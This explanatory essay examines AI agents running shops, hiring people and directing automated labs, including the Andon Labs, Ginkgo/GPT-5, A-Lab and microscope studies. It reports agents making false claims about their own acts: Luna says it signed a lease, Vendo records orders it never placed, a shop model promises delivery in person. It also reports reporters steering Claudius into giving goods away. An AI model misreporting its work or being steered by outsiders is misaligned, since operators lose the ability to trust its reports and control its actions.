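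In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan's account shows that the company was closely involved. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and had only given the worker warnings and arranged extra training. Andon Labs eventually asked it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* reports that Luna first suggested a formal warning, then recommended dismissal after further guidance. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

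Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) quotes the company's admission that Luna "needed a nudge". Luna also advised breaking the news in a conversation, which left the task to a human. It is unclear what the company would have done if Luna had stuck to a warning, so headlines saying that an AI fired somebody were at most partly accurate.

Luna had enough information to act. It knew who the worker was and knew about the lateness, or it could not have issued warnings. For the outcome of opening the shop on time, the first and third conditions were met. The second was not, because months of warnings did not change when the worker arrived, and Luna took no stronger measure until Andon Labs stepped in. The company's co-founder Lukas Petersson said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

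Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, retells an incident in which the same worker asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then changed its mind, but the worker bought them anyway. On another occasion Luna told the worker to "STOP" leaving, because nobody else was there to watch the shop. Unlike a heater, a worker can consider whether the manager will enforce an order. Another employee told Pirate Wires that the supervisor was "a damn near non-entity" and that the job was the easiest he had ever had.

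These incidents involved a model that Andon Labs has since replaced. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), published in December, shows a screen in the shop that lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the model behind Luna. A better model may well remember its own handbook, but it would still depend on workers being willing to turn up.

### False statements about its own acts

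Luna also made false statements. According to PYMNTS, citing NBC News, Luna told a journalist that the shop sold tea, which it didn't, and claimed to have signed the lease. Andon Labs had signed it, and the law required a human notary for the signing. Luna could order candles for the company because the company had authorised it and suppliers accepted its orders, but nobody had given it the same standing for the lease.

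A stranger case came from Project Vend, a 2025 experiment in which a Claude model ran a small shop at Anthropic's San Francisco office while people handled the goods. Andon Labs' later businesses grew out of this experiment. At one point the model told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees pointed out that a language model could not wear clothes or deliver orders in person.

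A shop owner can truthfully promise to deliver something tomorrow and then send an assistant, but not if the promise is to deliver it "in person", much as "butter your own bread" rules out having someone else do it. The model's words had their ordinary meanings, so its promise was false rather than meaningless, and the first condition for effective reference was met. The second condition was not met for delivery in person, and the employees supplied the correction that the third requires. If the model had asked one of them to carry the snacks across the office, the customer would have received the same snacks.

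False records can do more harm than false promises, because the agent may act on them later. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 journalists at Fortune asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. Overwhelmed by requests, Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded that it had obtained items when it hadn't. It then ordered everything the night before, and the goods arrived barely in time.

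Vendo's words referred to the right goods, and its late orders did get them delivered. The problem was its notes, which recorded what should have happened as though it had. A badly designed lamp at Three Mile Island misled operators in a similar way, but Vendo wrote its misleading report itself. A supplier's confirmation or a photograph of the delivery would have been better evidence. Lukas Petersson said that the agent did very well with a single task but struggled with a hundred at once.

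### How much the people steer

People other than an agent's staff can also influence it. In late 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let an agent called Claudius run a vending machine in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal. According to PYMNTS, reporters persuaded it to cut every price to zero and to buy a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, all of which it gave away. The machine ended up with a loss of more than $1,000. Claudius's orders had their intended effects, since the fish arrived, but the reporters had chosen the goal. Vendo did better in its test with the Fortune journalists, where it rejected a request backed by a forged letter on hotel notepaper.

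Developers sometimes describe these agents as more independent than the details suggest. Lukas Petersson told Fortune that they run real businesses with no human decision-makers (Lichtenberg). In *On Running a Real Business*, a post written less than two weeks after the shop opened, Luna said that it made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and that it owned the outcomes. As an example, it said it had ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards without prior approval. Luna acknowledged in the same post that it had no body and asked the staff or the "Board" for help with physical tasks and broken tools.

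The claim about routine orders is plausible, since nobody has suggested that a person picked the greeting cards. But the agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, because the agent wrongly believed it had signed the lease. The August dismissal also shows that one question from the company could matter more than many decisions about stock.

A newer trial tries to measure this. The AI company Reflection, working with Andon Labs, has put its model Beam in charge of a vending business in its New York office. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the number and type of human interventions as a measure of how independently the model operates. Andon Labs also caps Beam's spending and requires a person to approve bank transfers. The count should be useful, but it would be easy to miss repairs that nobody thinks of as interventions because they are part of someone's job,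 such as a barista taking sandwiches off the menu when the bread hasn't come.

### A marketplace for hiring people

Mona and Luna dealt with the same few workers for months, but agents can also hire strangers for single tasks through RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026. An agent can connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools, or through an ordinary software interface. The agent can then search for people by skill, place and hourly rate, book them, and pay through escrow, which holds the money until the task is complete. People can also post tasks on the website.

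Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded all 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 204 came through the web page and 99, about a third, through the two software channels. This split is fairly reliable because the site assigns a different kind of identifier to each channel. It doesn't establish how many agents were hiring, because a person can write a script that posts listings and an agent can operate a web browser. The 99 listings also came from only 28 distinct identifiers. One account, Clawdia, posted a listing for an urgent physical delivery, but the researchers could not rule out that a human was behind it.

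A separate label is meant to show what kind of poster created each listing. It read "human" for 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from the software channels. A later study of 779 listings found that 87% were labeled as posted by a human. If the site was still assigning the label in the same way, that figure is poor evidence of how rarely agents use the site. Workers can't rely on the label either to tell whether a task came from a human.

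Many people were willing to do the work. The site claimed 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, and the 303 listings had attracted 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 per listing. The median pay was $25 per worker. But about 92% of the listings allowed remote work, so few required someone to be in a particular place and move something there.

It is harder to tell whether anyone did the work. Of the 37 listings marked "completed", 35 had no record of a worker taking the job. Mehta and Deshkumar conclude that whoever posts a listing can close it by hand even if nobody has taken the job. The site can also fail to record work that was done. One of the researchers applied for a small online task, did it and submitted a screenshot as proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid.

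An agent that treated "completed" as proof of delivery would therefore be relying on a status that didn't reflect whether the work was done. A listing can meet the first condition for effective reference by describing the right parcel and address. Whether most of these listings meet the second is unknown, because nobody has followed them to see what happened. The "completed" status fails the third condition, and outside researchers had to discover this. An agent could do better by requiring a photograph or asking the recipient whether the parcel had come.

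Strangers hired for a single task are also less able to catch a foolish order, because they see little beyond the task description. The baristas in Stockholm could object to the eggs because they knew the kitchen. If Mona had paid a courier through the site to bring 120 eggs to the café, the courier could have delivered them as ordered without learning that there was no stove.

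## Acting through automated laboratories

Laboratory robots follow instructions at least as literally as a courier hired for one delivery, but they can repeat a procedure thousands of times and measure the result each time. An agent that orders experiments from them gets far better reports than one that hires strangers, although it still has to interpret those reports.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a cloud laboratory as an automated laboratory that people run remotely through software, while robots do the experiments and return the data. Coscientist, a chemistry system that Boiko and colleagues published in 2023, was an early demonstration that a language model could direct laboratory robots. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, class it as a controlled physical experiment. Such experiments show what is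 feasible with one set of equipment, but provide little evidence about scale or long unattended operation.

### From a design to a filled well

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger trial at Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how OpenAI's model GPT-5 designed experiments in cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without living cells. The reaction combines DNA that encodes the protein with a lysate, the contents of broken-open bacteria, including the machinery that reads the DNA. It also needs salts, sugars, buffers and other reagents, and their proportions strongly affect how much protein it makes.

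GPT-5 wrote each design as a structured file describing one plastic plate with 384 small wells. Each plate tested 78 recipes in four wells each, and the remaining wells held standards and controls.

Before anything ran, software checked that the file's layout was right, that each recipe had the required number of copies, that the laboratory stocked every reagent, and that each volume was within the permitted range. The researchers had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as they needed, because some would fail. OpenAI says the checks prevented "paper experiments", which look plausible in text but which robots cannot carry out.

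Ginkgo's software turned each accepted design into instructions for the instruments. Each instrument sits on its own cart with a robotic arm, and a track carries plates from cart to cart. An ordinary well went through these steps:

1. A dispenser added 2 microlitres of a basic buffer.
2. An acoustic dispenser, which moves droplets with sound, added up to 11 microlitres of the reagents that GPT-5 had chosen.
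3. A liquid handler added 2 microlitres of DNA solution.
4. A dispenser added 5 microlitres of lysate and shook the plate for 30 seconds.
5. A plate reader confirmed that the standards and the lysate were there.
6. An incubator kept the plate at 30 °C, usually for 20 hours.
7. A second plate reader measured how brightly each well glowed.

The last step measured protein by its brightness, because the test protein, sfGFP, glows green. To convert brightness into grams per litre, the software compared each well with known concentrations of purified sfGFP on the same plate. The laboratory then sent GPT-5 a file of the protein yields.

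Ginkgo's staff wrote the procedures that the robots followed, and GPT-5 chose what went into the wells. In some other systems, the AI does more of the work of writing procedures. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes one from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that translates a scientist's goal into instructions for a laboratory robot and checks its own work for errors.

Software can check a design against a stock list, but it can't tell whether a reagent has come out of solution. This happened to some reagents in the first round, so the right volume of liquid could contain too little of the reagent on the label. Copies of the same recipe on one plate sometimes varied by more than 40%. GPT-5 criticised this variation in its notebook entries about the data, but finding the cause took people with access to the bottles. Ginkgo's staff tested the solutions by hand and changed several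 of them, which reduced the typical variation to 17%.

### Six rounds of experiments

The goal was to make sfGFP at the lowest possible cost per gram. The baseline was the best recipe Olsen and colleagues had published in August 2025, which cost $698 per gram.

| Round | Plates | What GPT-5 had to work with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | Only what it had learned in training |
| 2 | 32 | Yields from round 1 |
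| 3 | 64 | More yields, and some extra reagents that it had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | A computer, the web, Olsen and colleagues' paper, fuller data, and better DNA and lysate |
| 5 | 62 | Much the same as in round 4 |
| 6 | 128 | The same, but experts' grading criteria decided which designs ran |

The best cost per gram fell in every round. OpenAI says the six rounds tested more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates. Smith and colleagues count 29,527 recipes on 480 plates in those rounds, and give the larger figures as totals for the six months.

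A large improvement came in round 4, when GPT-5 had new tools and the experiments used better DNA and lysate. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out that this makes it hard to say how much of the gain came from the tools and how much from the materials.

The fuller data included how long each plate had spent in the incubator. The procedure called for 20 hours, but a plate could stay in for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. In the earlier rounds GPT-5 received only the yields, so it could have attributed protein to a recipe when it came from the extra time.

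In the first three rounds, a second language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored GPT-5's designs before the laboratory ran the preferred ones. The best recipes came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs. Smith and colleagues couldn't establish that the scores predicted anything, and testing on plates was a much better way to judge the designs.

### What made the protein cheaper

The cheapest recipe made sfGFP at $422 per gram, 40% below the baseline, and yielded 3.04 grams per litre, compared with 2.39. A litre of the baseline mixture cost $1,676. Multiplying the new recipe's cost per gram by its yield gives a cost of about $422 × 3.04 = $1,283 per litre, so the new mixture was 23% cheaper per litre and made 27% more protein.

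Most of the saving per litre doesn't seem to have come from GPT-5. The cost of reagents other than lysate and DNA fell from $60 to $26 per gram of protein, a saving of about $65 per litre. The other $330 or so came from using less lysate and DNA than Olsen and colleagues had, and the standard procedure fixed those amounts for every reaction. GPT-5's main achievement was to find mixtures that made more protein from the smaller amounts.

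Even that achievement is hard to measure exactly, because Smith and colleagues took the baseline's figures from the published paper and did not report testing the two recipes side by side with the same lysate, so some of the extra protein may have come from Ginkgo's improved lysate and DNA.

The yields behind the 40% figure also came from small tubes that staff prepared by hand. In the robots' 384-well plates, the same recipe produced only 0.29 grams per litre, probably because less oxygen reached the liquid. Another of GPT-5's recipes produced 0.78 grams per litre in the plates but cost more per gram in the tubes. The robots' readings were good evidence about reactions in plates, but people had to find out which results also held in tubes.

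The study covered one protein and one cell-free system. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the recipes on twelve other proteins, a standard laboratory gel showed only six of them, and a second test detected nine. All the researchers were current or former employees of OpenAI or Ginkgo, which paid for the work.

### Which ties the laboratory supplied

People at Ginkgo made the lysate from fermented bacteria, prepared the stock solutions, and loaded and unloaded the robots. The paper names eight people who did the loading and the experiments by hand, and six who monitored the laboratory remotely. GPT-5 relied on their work to connect the name of each reagent to a particular bottle. It also relied on the dispensers to turn a volume in the file into an amount of liquid, and on the purified protein on each plate to relate brightness to grams per litre.

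GPT-5 supplied the recipes and the chemical knowledge behind them. Before it had seen Olsen and colleagues' paper, it identified nucleotides, the building blocks of RNA, as some of the most expensive ingredients and suggested cheaper substances that the lysate might turn into nucleotides. Several of these substances turned out to be important in that paper's recipe too. Ginkgo bought the suggested reagents that were commercially available and added them to the stock list.

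In this case, GPT-5 had learned the name of a chemical from text, and its request for the chemical led people to newly link that name to a bottle the robots could use. GPT-5 also suggested several enzymes, but Ginkgo couldn't buy most of them. GPT-5 could still refer to those enzymes, as any chemist can, but none of its commands could put them into a well.

Only two of the 480 plates had basic design errors. In one, GPT-5 overrode the required volume of buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the staff changed the software to reject such designs. In the other, GPT-5's code converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand, which left wells containing only glucose and ribose. The file passed every check. Like the thruster data for Mars Climate Orbiter, it was correctly formatted but contained wrong numbers, though here the mistake was clear as soon as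 the plate came back without any protein.

GPT-5 had effective reference to protein yields in the plates because its files named real reagents, different recipes changed the yield, and the measurements revealed bad designs. It is less clear that it had effective reference to the cost of protein in general, which also depends on prices, the container and the choice of protein.

### Real powders with disputed names

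An automated laboratory can also handle materials competently and still be wrong about what it has made. A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders. Models trained on published recipes choose the ingredients and the temperature, and a separate algorithm suggests new routes when a recipe fails, so A-Lab isn't a single language-model agent like GPT-5. Robots mix the powders, heat them in furnaces, grind the product and examine it with X-rays.

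In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds (71%) in 17 days, and they called the compounds novel.

To identify a product, A-Lab measured the angles at which X-rays scattered from the powder. The positions and heights of the resulting peaks depend on how the atoms are arranged. Software predicted which compounds were present, then used a technique called Rietveld refinement to adjust models of their crystals until the calculated pattern fitted the measured one. If the target compound seemed to make up more than half of the powder, A-Lab counted the attempt as a success and stopped trying to make that compound.

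Ginkgo's plates contained purified samples of the protein being measured. A-Lab had no equivalent, because it was trying to make compounds for which it had no measured diffraction patterns. It instead compared its powders' patterns with ones calculated from predicted crystal structures.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They examined the 36 products that A-Lab's team had classed as full successes, including two that had needed human help, and found errors in the analysis of 35. A case could have more than one kind of error. In 18 cases the calculated pattern fitted the data very badly, and in 24 there was no evidence that the atoms had the predicted arrangement. They accepted that A-Lab had made 3 of its 58 targets, but other chemists had already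 reported all three.

The dispute about arrangement concerns order and disorder. In an ordered crystal of magnesium and copper, for example, each metal has its own set of positions, whereas in a disordered one the two metals share positions at random. A-Lab worked only from predictions of ordered crystals, because disorder is difficult to calculate. Chemists already knew disordered versions of many of these crystals.

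X-rays sometimes cannot distinguish the ordered and disordered versions of a material. For one target containing magnesium and copper, the main sign of order would have been an extra peak at 9.3 degrees, but A-Lab's measurements started at 10 degrees. Five other products were probably variants of the pigment Naples yellow. In some of these, the metals that should have been ordered scatter X-rays almost equally, so the difference would have been hard to see even in a perfect measurement. Susan Latturner, a chemist who was not involved in either study, told Chemistry World that many of A-Lab's products gave identical patterns because they were slightly different mixtures with the same structure.

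The analysis by Leeman and colleagues also had limits. They recovered the X-ray data from published graphs and did not present their alternative identifications as final. Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, answered early criticism by saying that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and that a person could certainly do a better analysis.

In January 2026, Szymanski and colleagues published an *Author Correction*. They explained that "novel" had meant new to A-Lab's prediction software and not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, and re-analysed the X-ray patterns of the other 40 reported successes by hand. They confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive. Reviewers assessed this new analysis. The paper now has the title *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*,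 without the word "novel", and reports 36 successes out of 57 targets. (These are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined.)

Part of the gap between 3 successes and 36 comes from a disagreement about what counts as the target, rather than about what was in the crucibles. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a compound as a success, and Leeman and colleagues do not. A-Lab often succeeded if its target was any powder with the right elements and roughly the right structure, but it mostly lacked evidence that it had made the predicted crystal. The dispute over the badly fitting patterns is more factual, and the re-analysis by hand addresses it more directly.

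*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) points out that evidence from an automated laboratory can support the claim that the laboratory reached its targets by stated criteria without supporting the claim that the products are new. A-Lab's original paper made both claims.

A-Lab's whole process worked for a calcium iron phosphate. Its algorithm found that the first recipe stalled at an intermediate stage and chose a route through a different intermediate, which raised the yield by about 70%. This was also the only product whose X-ray data convinced Leeman and colleagues. A-Lab could steer towards this outcome because its reports identified the compound correctly.

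If A-Lab mistakes a known material for its target, it stops looking for a better recipe, so the error affects the search as well as the final report. A-Lab's robotic arms, furnaces and several grams of product could not make up for an X-ray measurement that didn't distinguish between the possible materials.

### Knowing about a microscope and operating one

Operating an instrument is a different skill from interpreting its results. In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a real atomic force microscope, which measures a surface by moving a very fine tip across it. Their system, AILA, lets a model look up the microscope's documentation, write short programs that control it, and analyse the images. They built a set of 100 tasks called AFMBench and ran each task three times with each of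 four models.

GPT-4o did best, with an overall success rate of 65%. It succeeded in 88.3% of the tasks that depended only on documentation, but in only 23.3% of those that also required image analysis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had outperformed the other models on earlier materials science questions, but did much worse than GPT-4o on the microscope tasks. To check whether AILA's software was the cause, the researchers connected Claude to the microscope in a different way, and got similar results.

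The errors help to explain why skill at answering questions was a poor guide to skill at operating the microscope. Most of GPT-4o's failures came from faulty code, which caused 21.7% of all its runs to fail. A model can correctly describe how to take an image and still write a program that doesn't work on this particular microscope. In another 5.7% of runs, GPT-4o departed from its instructions, which Mandal and colleagues call sleepwalking and regard as a safety problem for automated laboratories.

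These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones write code far better, so the scores are out of date. The result still matters for the borrowed grounding argument, whose second premise requires a competent user. An exam in materials science doesn't show that an agent can use a given microscope competently, so the test has to use the microscope, or at least something that responds as the microscope would.

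### An agent that left four values blank

A more recent system gives the language model a much narrower job. In *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories*, Wakabayashi and Ogawa (2026) used an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check measurements of 203 thin films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor. An automated laboratory had grown the films in an earlier project. The agent worked on stored measurements and did not control any equipment.

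The quantity of interest was the Urbach energy, a measure of a film's optical quality. An instrument shines light through the film and records the fraction *T* that gets through at each photon energy *E*. A fixed program then calculates how strongly the film absorbs light:

absorption = −ln(*T*) ÷ thickness

In a suitable range of energies, the logarithm of the absorption rises linearly with *E*. The slope is 1 divided by the Urbach energy, so a steeper line means a smaller Urbach energy.

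The program uses a thickness of 55 nanometres for every film. If a film were really 60 nanometres thick, all its absorption values would be wrong by the same factor. This would move the line up or down without changing its slope, so the Urbach energy would still be right. An agent can rely on a result even when one of the numbers behind it is wrong, if the error cancels out.

The program found an acceptable straight line for 183 films and failed for 20. The agent had up to three attempts to repair each failure. It could move the range of energies slightly or relax the standard for a good fit, but it could not alter the measurements or calculate a value itself. It recovered 16 values this way. For the other four films, it reported that the data did not support a reliable value.

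One of these four had no clear point at which absorption began to rise, and its curve kept bending where it should have been straight. With looser rules, the program could probably have fitted a line to some part of the curve and returned a number. An automated laboratory might then have used that number to choose its next experiment. A blank is more useful, because it can prompt the laboratory to repeat the measurement or try another instrument.

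The 16 recovered values call for some caution. In 13 cases the agent lowered the threshold for a good fit from 0.995 to no lower than 0.989, where 1 is a perfect fit. These changes are small, and the agent also checked whether the answer stayed stable when the range moved slightly. But Wakabayashi and Ogawa made no new measurements, so nothing beyond the original data confirms the recovered values.

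The agent also accepted all 183 values that the program had produced by itself. The study doesn't show whether the agent would notice a calculation that finished normally but gave a wrong answer. A-Lab had this kind of problem. Its software returned an identification that looked complete, and outside chemists had to point out what was missing.

### Which parts of the loop are about the sample

A simple way to find out which parts of an automated laboratory depend on the sample is to ask what would have changed if the sample had been different.

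If a well had contained less protein, it would have glowed less brightly, so the reading is about the contents of that well. But the brightness doesn't identify the well, so the laboratory records where each plate is as the robots move it. If somebody swapped two plates just before the final reading, both would still have good standards and believable yields, but GPT-5 would match every recipe on them with the wrong result.

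A-Lab's X-ray patterns were also about its powders, because a powder with a clearly different structure would have produced different peaks. The claim that the metals were ordered often fails the same test, because a disordered powder would have given nearly the same pattern and A-Lab would have reported the same compound. That claim came from the prediction A-Lab started with, so it was an interpretation of the powder rather than a measurement.

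GPT-5's explanations of the measured yields are interpretations too. In the last round, reactions that contained a cheap chemical called spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without it. GPT-5 explained the difference by saying that chemicals like spermidine stabilise DNA and RNA and help the cell machinery to work. Smith and colleagues found its explanations plausible but said they needed further experiments. The reactions with spermidine may also have differed from the others in other ways.

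A-Lab's reports were about real powders even when they named the wrong compound, just as Martha's false belief was about the real Barack Obama. Szymanski and colleagues could therefore reanalyze the same X-ray patterns more than two years later and correct the identifications without remaking the powders. If A-Lab had lost track of which pattern came from which crucible, no later analysis of the patterns could have recovered that information.

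## Tasks the interface was not built for

An interface connects symbols to the things its makers cared about, under the conditions they expected. A-Lab's X-ray equipment could show the rough structure of a powder, but often not whether its atoms were ordered. Many everyday goals also fall outside what an interface measures or controls, so the agent has no ready-made connection to borrow for them.

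Suppose an agent runs a steam-heated kettle in a jam factory, and the controller reports only temperature. It has to make jam that sets properly and doesn't taste burnt. Temperature is a good guide to whether the jam will set, because the boiling point rises as water boils off and the sugar becomes more concentrated. At sea level, jam is usually ready at about 105 °C, provided the fruit has enough pectin, the substance that makes jam gel. In a town 1,500 metres up, water boils at about 95 °C and jam is ready at about 100 °C, so an agent that waits for 105 °C will overcook every batch.

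Temperature is a poor guide to burning, because jam can scorch on the wall of the kettle while the thermometer in the middle reads 105 °C. The agent's word "burnt" still refers to burnt jam, but its temperature readings wouldn't show whether any jam had burnt. In the Stockholm café with no stove, Mona lacked a command that could boil an egg, whereas this agent lacks a report of burning, which a worker could supply by smelling the jam.

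### A gauge that covered five feet of a tower

An instrument can also mislead in conditions it was not designed for. In March 2005, staff at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) explains that the tower's level gauge covered only a 5-foot span near the bottom. The procedure called for a reading of 50%, but operators usually filled the tower higher because the level had dropped during past restarts. This time the liquid rose far above the gauge's range while the reading fell.

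| Time | Gauge reading | Level this implied | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The gauge used a displacer, a weight that hangs in the liquid. *Texas City Refinery explosion* (Gurung, Jayadeep and colleagues, 2020) reports that nobody had calibrated it for the density of this liquid. Once liquid covers the weight completely, adding more does not change the reading, but heating the liquid lowers it, because warm liquid is less dense and supports the weight less. Soon after 1:04 the tower overflowed, and the vapour exploded. The CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* reports 15 deaths and 180 injuries.

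The gauge was still responding to the liquid in the right tower, but its reading now depended on the liquid's density, not its level. People on site had few other ways to check the level, because a backup alarm failed to sound and dirt inside the sight glass hid the liquid. To use this gauge competently, an agent would have to know that a high reading could mean any level above the gauge, and that a falling reading might only mean the liquid was getting hotter.

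### The laser that nobody built from papers alone

Some of what a job requires may never have been written down, so an agent can't find it in a manual or a sensor reading. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, which produces pulses of infrared light from carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser in 1970. It wasn't especially expensive, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

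Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built or were building a laser, and later of five in North America. He found nobody who had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one.

In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins describes a detail that the written sources didn't convey. A circuit diagram shows that a large capacitor connects to the laser's top electrode, but not how long the lead between them should be. People working from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead was then too long, and the laser didn't work because the lead had too much inductance (resistance to rapid changes in current). Visitors to a working laser saw that its builders had made a metal frame to hold the capacitor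 close to the electrode.

Visits often weren't enough either, because the experienced builders didn't fully understand what made their own lasers work. One laboratory gave visitors equations for the shape of the electrodes and left them with the impression that the shape had to be very precise. Another laboratory found such electrodes impossibly hard to make. A third built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

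*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) defines tacit knowledge broadly, as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on in person but have not put, or cannot put, into words, formulas or diagrams. This includes tricks that an expert hides or has no space to print. It also includes important details that never come up because the expert and the learner are paying attention to different things. Some knowledge has to be shown or felt, and some lies in things the expert does without realising they are important. The definition also covers abilities like speaking one's native language, which people can do without knowing how.

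These obstacles differ for an agent because the right length for a lead is easy to put in a message once somebody has noticed that it matters, while knowing by feel how tightly to hold a fragile part is much harder to convey. Collins also describes how difficult procedures become routine as scientists learn to explain what they were doing or build equipment that makes the skill unnecessary. A task that an agent cannot do this year may therefore be an ordinary tool call later.

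### Hiring someone who has the skill

When someone already has the skill a task needs and success is easy to recognise, an agent can hire that person and borrow the skill, much as it borrows a technician's ability to find the right tube. An agent that wanted a TEA laser in 1972, for example, could have paid someone who had already built one, without learning anything about inductance. It could have checked the result easily, because the beam was strong enough to make a laboratory wall smoke.

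Borrowing a skill doesn't work if nobody has it yet. The first TEA laser came from trial and error, despite written and verbal assurances that the principle couldn't work. One researcher who developed a later version told Collins he had four conflicting theories of how it worked. An agent could pay people to experiment in the same way, but the outcome would be uncertain.

It can also be hard to tell who has the skill. Collins's second case concerns how long a vibrating sapphire crystal keeps ringing. Physicists express this as a quality factor, and a team in Moscow had reported values up to 400 million. For about 20 years no laboratory in the West got close. In 1998 a group from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high value. The physicist left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20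 ways of suspending it, without success. When they wrote to him, he checked his records and found that this crystal wasn't as good as he had said.

The Glasgow group still trusted him, though an outsider would have taken him for a bluffer making excuses. They were right to. After he returned in 1999 with another crystal and worked with them for a week, they measured a value above 100 million. Among other things, he had shown them how to run the thread that held the crystal across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear to grease it. Some of the Glasgow physicists turned out to have skin too dry for this.

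Their leader explained that the visitor had correctly predicted whether a change would make the measurement better or worse. An agent could collect part of this evidence by asking a worker to predict the effect of each change and recording which predictions were right. The leader also said that they had hardly needed to speak, and an agent communicating by text would miss whatever they learned without words.

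Experts sometimes disagree about what counts as success. In the early 1970s, physicists were arguing about whether a working gravitational-wave detector should detect anything. Collins could see whether a TEA laser worked, but he had no such test for the detectors. An agent that hired two physicists from opposite sides would have received two confident and incompatible reports. It could pass on the disagreement, but paying a third physicist wouldn't necessarily settle it.

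### Novices with a language model

If no skilled worker is available, an agent might try to talk an unskilled one through the job. The best evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study that randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models, while the other 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone worked on a set of biology tasks without human guidance, in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The judges didn't know which group had produced the results.

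The main measure was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further before they got stuck.

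The trial could easily have missed a real benefit, because so few people finished. Its designers had expected success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. But novices in both groups did much better than expected on one task thought to depend heavily on tacit skill. People can evidently overestimate as well as underestimate how much of a job is tacit.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the difference between their results isn't a precise estimate of the effect of hands-on work.

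The trial also didn't quite test an agent directing a worker, because the novices decided what to ask. 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture. An agent directing the work could ask for a photograph after every step and send a video of the next one. Current models are also better than those in the trial. But a novice would still have to carry out the instructions by hand, and a photograph might not show what they did wrong.

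### Acting and checking in simulated settings

An agent may fail to use what an interface provides. In *Words to World*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 11 families of tasks in which a model had to act, look at the result and correct its mistakes. The robot arms, cameras, homes and laboratory were simulated, but some tasks used recorded patient data or real documents. Each model worked through a harness, the software that carries its tool calls and returns the results. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and the scores below cover 12 combinations of model and harness.

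| Task | What the score measures | Lowest to highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph an identity document | Photographs that passed all seven quality checks | 85–95% |
| Run a smart home | Goals met, including timing and safety | 45–99% |
| Carry out a laboratory experiment | Average score, with credit for partial success | 59–85% |
| Recognise a partly hidden object | Correct answers based on a usable view | 35–80% |
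| Photograph a product from five views | Sets in which every view was good enough | 10–70% |
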